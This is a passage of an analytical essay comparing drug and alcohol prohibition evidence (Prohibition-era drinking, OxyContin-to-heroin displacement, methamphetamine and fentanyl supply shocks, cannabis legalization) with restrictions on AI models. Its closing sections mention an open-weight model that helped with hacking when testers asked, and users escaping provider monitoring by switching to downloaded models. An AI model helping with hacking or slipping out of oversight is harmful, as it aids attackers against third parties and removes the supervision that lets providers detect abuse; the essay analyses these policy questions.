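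Banks and broadcasters already needed encryption and satellites when American rules restricted their export, so they looked for other sellers. Most governments never tried to get nuclear weapons, so controls had to hold back only the few that did. Demand for general-purpose AI models is more like demand for encryption, since hundreds of millions of people already use them for work and study. Far fewer people want a model that can break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. The nuclear record therefore supports restricting those particular abilities more than it supports restricting a whole model, although a government that badly wants such abilities may still develop them itself.

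## Drug and alcohol prohibition

Export controls mostly affect companies and governments, whereas bans on alcohol and drugs apply to millions of ordinary people, many of whom wanted the product long before the ban. The best-known example is American Prohibition, which lasted from January 1920 to December 1933 and is widely remembered as a failure.

### Whether Prohibition reduced drinking

Prohibition outlawed making, selling and transporting alcohol, but not drinking it. Nobody kept reliable records of illegal sales, so economists have to estimate consumption from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used deaths from cirrhosis (a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking), deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. In simplified form, their method assumes that each of these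 measures, *C*, depends on alcohol consumption, *A*:

*C* = α + β*A*.

They estimated α and β from years with records of legal sales, then used (*C* − α)/β to estimate consumption during Prohibition. They found that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60% or 70% within several years.

The method assumes that drinking affected these measures the same way before and during Prohibition. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found a correlation of 0.75 between average drinking and cirrhosis deaths across 16 countries, so drinking accounts for a little over half of the variation in those deaths. Cirrhosis also usually takes years to develop, and drunkenness arrests depend on policing as well as drinking.

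A bigger problem is that cirrhosis deaths fell before Prohibition began. The death rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997, but it had almost reached its 1920 level by 1919, so Prohibition cannot have caused that earlier fall. After allowing for other influences, Dills and Miron estimate that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by only 10% to 20%.

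Some of the earlier fall may have come from other restrictions. The federal government raised alcohol taxes in 1916 and closed distilleries in 1917 and breweries in 1918. Many states also had their own bans, though some were weak, such as Alabama's, which let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. Dills and Miron found that the state bans had little effect on cirrhosis. *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?* (Law and Marks, 2020) used better data on when the bans took effect and found that they significantly reduced alcohol-related deaths.

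Dills, Jacobson and Miron, in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, studied drunkenness arrests in up to 599 cities. They estimate that Prohibition cut arrests by 20% to 30% in 1920–22 but had roughly no effect in 1923–25. The later estimate is less reliable than it looks, because arrests were still 36% to 52% below their pre-1918 average and the statistical model attributes the gap to other national changes, such as a different age structure. In one version of the model, a rise of one percentage point in the share of people aged 15 to 24 is associated with about 42% more arrests. Young people are very unlikely to have had so large an effect, so this variable probably reflects something else that changed in those years, which could include Prohibition.

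Legal sales after repeal also suggest a large fall in drinking. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) reports that consumption per person in 1934 was 37% of its 1910 peak. It rose to 58% of the peak by 1939 and did not pass it until the 1970s. The Great Depression partly explains the low 1934 figure, which may also leave out alcohol still bought from bootleggers.

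| Measure | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption estimated from several measures | Before Prohibition and early in it | About −70% |
| Consumption estimated from several measures | Before Prohibition and late in it | −30% to −40% |
| Cirrhosis deaths | With and without Prohibition, other influences held constant | −10% to −20% |
| Drunkenness arrests, 1920–22 | With and without Prohibition, other influences held constant | −20% to −30% |
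| Drunkenness arrests, 1923–25 | With and without Prohibition, other influences held constant | About zero |
| Recorded consumption | 1910 and 1934 | −63% |

These estimates differ on how much Prohibition reduced drinking, but none indicates that it increased drinking. If some people drank more because alcohol was forbidden, others cut back by at least as much.

### Less drinking and more bootlegging

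Bootlegging grew enormously during Prohibition even though people drank less. Before 1920, most American drinkers could buy from legal brewers and distillers, but afterward nearly all commercial supply was illegal. If drinking recovered to 65% of its earlier level, the illegal trade grew from a small part of the market to about two-thirds the size of the entire market before Prohibition.

Bootleggers' income may have grown even more. Jacks and colleagues cite estimates that alcohol cost at least five times as much during Prohibition. At five times the price, people who drank 65% as much would have spent 3.25 times as much on it as before. The illegal trade could therefore have boomed while drinking was down by about a third. However, Miron (1999) suggests in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* that prices may not have risen much, perhaps because illegal sellers could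 avoid taxes and regulations cheaply.

Illegal alcohol was also more dangerous. Bootleggers sold badly distilled liquor and redistilled industrial alcohol, to which the government had ordered manufacturers to add methanol, a poison that is very hard to remove. Jacks and colleagues estimated the effect of repeal by comparing cities that legalized alcohol at different times after 1933. Deaths from accidents not involving cars, which include poisonings, fell by 11.6% when a city allowed alcohol sales again. That amounts to 3,277 fewer urban deaths a year.

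But VoxEU's *Legalise it*, which describes related work by the same researchers, attributes 4,493 additional infant deaths a year to repeal, possibly because some women drank more during pregnancy. If that is right, Prohibition made each drink more dangerous but still saved lives in the short run by reducing how much people drank.

### The iron law of prohibition

Richard Cowan, who later led a group campaigning to legalize marijuana, proposed the "iron law of prohibition" in a 1986 essay: "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become." Smugglers have to hide what they carry, so they prefer products that pack more doses into less space.

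Beer is about 5% alcohol and spirits about 40%, so a smuggler must hide 20 liters of beer or 2.5 liters of spirits to deliver a liter of pure alcohol. Suppose, for example, that a liter of pure alcohol costs $10 to make in either form, and that hiding each liter of liquid costs $1. The beer then costs $30 and the spirits $12.50. If stricter enforcement raises the cost of hiding each liter to $3, the beer costs $70 and the spirits $17.50. Beer drinkers now have a strong reason to switch to spirits, even if they prefer beer.

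The record of alcohol Prohibition fits this well. An opinion article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes drug prohibition, reports that beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by 270%. Spirits and fortified wine grew from 40% of the alcohol people drank to almost 90%. People quickly returned to beer and ordinary wine after repeal, so their tastes had probably not changed much.

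Fentanyl looks like an even better example. It provides 20 times as many retail doses as the same weight of heroin, according to Brookings' *How should drug policy respond to surging supplies of dangerous drugs?* Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) cites one researcher's estimate that all the illegal fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would have fit into ten industrial barrels. In a widely cited 2017 article, the public health experts Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis argued that efforts to suppress the opioid supply had pushed users from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl.

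But fentanyl is also much cheaper to make. Making it doesn't require poppy fields or good weather, and in some markets a dollar now buys ten times as many doses as it did in 2013. Traffickers would have had good reason to switch even if nobody had been inspecting their cargo. Both drugs were already illegal, so prohibition alone does not explain why the switch happened when it did.

Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that smugglers do not always minimize bulk. Many fentanyl pills that reach the United States weigh 120 milligrams but contain only about 2 milligrams of the drug. If concealment mattered so much, he argues, traffickers would ship the pure drug and press the pills after crossing the border. Keith Humphreys of Stanford University adds that cannabis became stronger after many states legalized it, and that cigarette makers added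 nicotine to their legal product because it made them more money.

Beletsky himself told an interviewer that the iron law of prohibition is "not an ironclad law". Enforcement does favor compact products when it makes bulky ones more expensive, but the size of the effect depends on what else is changing. For fentanyl, the fall in production costs may have mattered more.

Enforcement can also cause deaths without making drugs stronger. A study of Marion County, Indiana, found more fatal overdoses for up to three weeks after police seized opioids nearby. The researchers think people who lost their usual dealer bought from strangers and could not judge the dose.

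### OxyContin users who moved to heroin

People who misused OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller, often crushed the pills to snort or inject them. In August 2010, the manufacturer replaced the drug with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. The change was sudden, nationwide and limited to one product, and heroin remained available.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for when trends in opioid use and deaths changed direction. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Those deaths rose faster where people had previously had more access to both heroin and prescription opioids. Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented.

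*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. Heroin deaths rose much more in the states with the most misuse, and there was less evidence that total opioid deaths fell there. The comparison helps rule out national causes, such as a general fall in heroin prices, which should have affected states with little OxyContin misuse too.

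This is displacement, with users who wanted an opioid moving to another one. There is no sign that the new pill made people want OxyContin more. But a one-for-one replacement of deaths does not mean that every user switched, because heroin is more dangerous. Suppose that *M* people stop misusing OxyContin, which kills a share *d* of its users each year, and that a share *s* of them move to heroin, which kills *k* times as large a share. The change prevents *Md* deaths and causes *sMkd*. The two are equal when

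*s* = 1/*k*.

If heroin were four times as deadly as OxyContin, the change would save no lives even if three-quarters of former OxyContin users quit opioids and the rest switched to heroin. A restriction can therefore greatly reduce use without reducing harm if those who switch use a more dangerous drug. Neither study measures conclusively how many people avoided addiction because the new pill was harder to misuse, a benefit that would grow over time.

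### Cutting off the ingredients

In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracked what happened to the market and to users' health.

| Measure | Change after the action |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | −50% |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | −35% |
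| Use among people under arrest | −55% |

Few drug operations have had such a large effect, but the price returned to its original level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

When supply of the drug shrank in 1995, its price rose and use fell, as expected in a shortage. Both moved back toward their earlier levels once supply recovered. If the shortage had also made people want the drug more, the price should have stayed above its old level, or use should have risen past its own. However, use had been rising before the action, so a small increase in demand would be hard to detect.

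Later state limits on the sale of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine had a different result. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that they cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but it found no evidence that people used less of the drug. Most of those laboratories were small, and larger producers, many of them in Mexico, could replace their output.

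A more recent shortage seems to have lasted longer. Deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023, then fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that a supply disruption caused much of the fall, possibly because China tightened its controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, summarizes their evidence. The average purity of seized powder fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024, and the number of seizures fell by 37%. Reddit users began complaining of a "drought" in July 2023.

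Deaths in Canada also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. Canadian traffickers make their own fentanyl instead of importing it from Mexico, but they also rely on Chinese chemicals, so a shortage of those chemicals would explain why both countries changed at once. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* notes that some people instead credit programs that make drug use safer, or think that many of the people at highest risk had already died. Both explanations could also apply to Canada. The link to diplomacy is weaker than the link to supply, because the American and Chinese presidents agreed to cooperate in November 2023, months after the shortage began.

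The methamphetamine and fentanyl shortages count against a simple version of the iron law, since the drugs became weaker when supply tightened. This is probably because the controls made the active ingredient scarce, which led dealers to stretch it with filler. Smuggling favors less filler when the difficulty is hiding the product. Whether a restriction makes an illegal product stronger or weaker therefore depends on where in the supply chain it applies.

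### Cannabis after legalization

If a ban makes a product more attractive, lifting the ban should remove that added attraction. Since 2012, 24 American states and the District of Columbia have legalized cannabis for adults, so researchers have many chances to look for this effect. Legalization also makes cannabis easier to get, so use could rise even if the ban had attracted some people. A rise would mean only that the ban had deterred more people than it attracted, which is the comparison in the break-even condition.

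Cannabis use among adults rose after legalization. *Asymmetric Effects of Recreational Marijuana Laws on Mental Health and Labor Markets* (Borbely, Lenhart and colleagues, 2026) compares states that legalized cannabis with states that had not yet done so. Legalization raised the share of people who had used it in the past year by 6.4 percentage points at ages 18 to 25 and by 3.3 points among older adults. *Use of Tobacco and Cannabis Following State-Level Cannabis Legalization* reports a similar rise of 3.3 points in the share who had used it in the past 30 days. That effect grew for four years, then shrank in the fifth to 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

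Some of the increase may come from people admitting to cannabis use they hid from survey-takers when it was illegal. Shops and advertising, rather than the law itself, may also have created some of the demand. But use grew the most among young adults, who should have been among the first to lose interest if being illegal had been an important part of cannabis's appeal.

Teenagers seem like the group most prone to reactance, although cannabis remains illegal for them everywhere. Healio's *Cannabis legalization has limited impact on teen use, study shows* (2024) reports that researchers at Boston College found little net change in teenagers' use. Each additional year of legal sales was associated with 8% higher odds that a teenager did not use cannabis at all and with 8% higher frequency of use, but neither result was statistically significant. Rebekah Levine Coley, who co-led the study, suggested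 that legalization may have moved cannabis sales from illegal dealers, who sell to anyone, to shops that check ages.

In California, researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, found that the share of teenage patients who had used cannabis in the past year did start to rise after the state legalized it in November 2016. It reached 8.1% in 2017, before shops opened, and 9.5% in 2018. Psychiatric News' *Teen Cannabis Use in California Rose With Legalization, Fell With COVID-19* reports that the study used more than 1.3 million questionnaires from patients aged 13 to 17. The rise before shops opened is the opposite of what the forbidden-fruit theory predicts. The researchers suggest that legalization made cannabis seem more acceptable and less risky. However, California also reduced penalties for minors, and flavored vaping products were spreading at the same time, so legalization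 may not explain the whole rise.

Cannabis shops may also affect how often teenagers use the drug. *Frequent cannabis use rose among California teens after legalization* (Hedrih, 2025) describes another study, which found that 11th graders used cannabis less often in cities without cannabis shops. But cities that ban shops may differ from other cities in ways that also affect teenagers, such as parents' attitudes.

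Germany offers a cleaner test of how forbidding a drug affects demand for it, because in 2024 it legalized cannabis possession and home growing for adults but did not allow ordinary shops to sell it. *One year after partial legalisation in Germany* (Orth, Eckhardt and Nitzsche, 2026) compared large national surveys from 2023 and 2025.

| Group | Used cannabis in past year, 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
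| Girls aged 12–17 | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| Boys aged 12–17 | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Women aged 18–25 | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Men aged 18–25 | 26.9% | 31.6% |

Only the rise among young men was statistically significant, and it continued a trend that began in 2008, when their rate of use was 14.8%. Use did not collapse in any group once it was no longer a crime for adults. But the survey could have missed a small drop caused by cannabis losing the appeal of being forbidden. If the ban had made 12% more young women want cannabis, as library bans did for the most-banned books, lifting it would have lowered their use by about two percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about four points on the change.

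Removing penalties for cannabis use without legalizing sales seems to change use little. *Expected population prevalence following decriminalization of recreational use of cannabis in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies that found no overall link between decriminalization and young adults' use of cannabis. For most people, then, whether cannabis was forbidden seems to have mattered less than how easily they could buy it and how acceptable it seemed.

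### How far AI models resemble drugs

Addiction is the most obvious difference between opioids and AI models. People who depend on opioids may keep buying them even when this badly damages their health and finances, and may accept heroin when pills run out. A programmer who loses access to Claude is less productive but doesn't go into withdrawal, and can wait, pay more or switch to a competitor. Fewer users would therefore probably take large risks to replace a blocked model than the OxyContin studies suggest.

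Drug users also have to keep buying, because each dose is gone once they take it. That is why hospital admissions fell almost at once during a shortage of chemicals in 1995. A provider can similarly cut off hosted access to a model, but leaked weights can be used indefinitely.

The iron law also barely applies to weights. Sending a large model over the internet costs only slightly more than sending a small one, so smugglers have no strong incentive to favor more powerful models. The law fits chips better, because smugglers have to move them physically. In 2025, smugglers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which each deliver more computing power, although legal buyers in other countries did the same.

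AI restrictions resemble drug restrictions much more closely when users have substitutes at hand. Evans and colleagues conclude that the benefits of the new OxyContin pill "are easily undone when readily available substitutes exist". Similarly, someone Anthropic turns away can download Kimi K3, which helped with hacking when testers asked it to. Quality can also fall in an illegal market, as it did for drinkers who bought redistilled industrial alcohol. Relay customers in China face a similar problem when they receive a cheaper model than they ordered, though a bad answer is seldom as harmful as the methanol in industrial alcohol.

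Oversight matters more for AI than for drugs because the people at risk may not be the users. A doctor who prescribes OxyContin can notice signs of addiction, and a provider that hosts a model can notice signs of an attack. A user who switches to a heroin dealer or a downloaded model loses that supervision. The condition *s* = 1/*k* applies here too. If people intending harm could do four times as much damage with an unmonitored model as with a monitored one, a restriction would stop reducing harm once a quarter of those it turned away had switched. But *k* could be below 1, because an open-weight model may be much less capable than the one the provider withheld. This was true for hacking until GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview.
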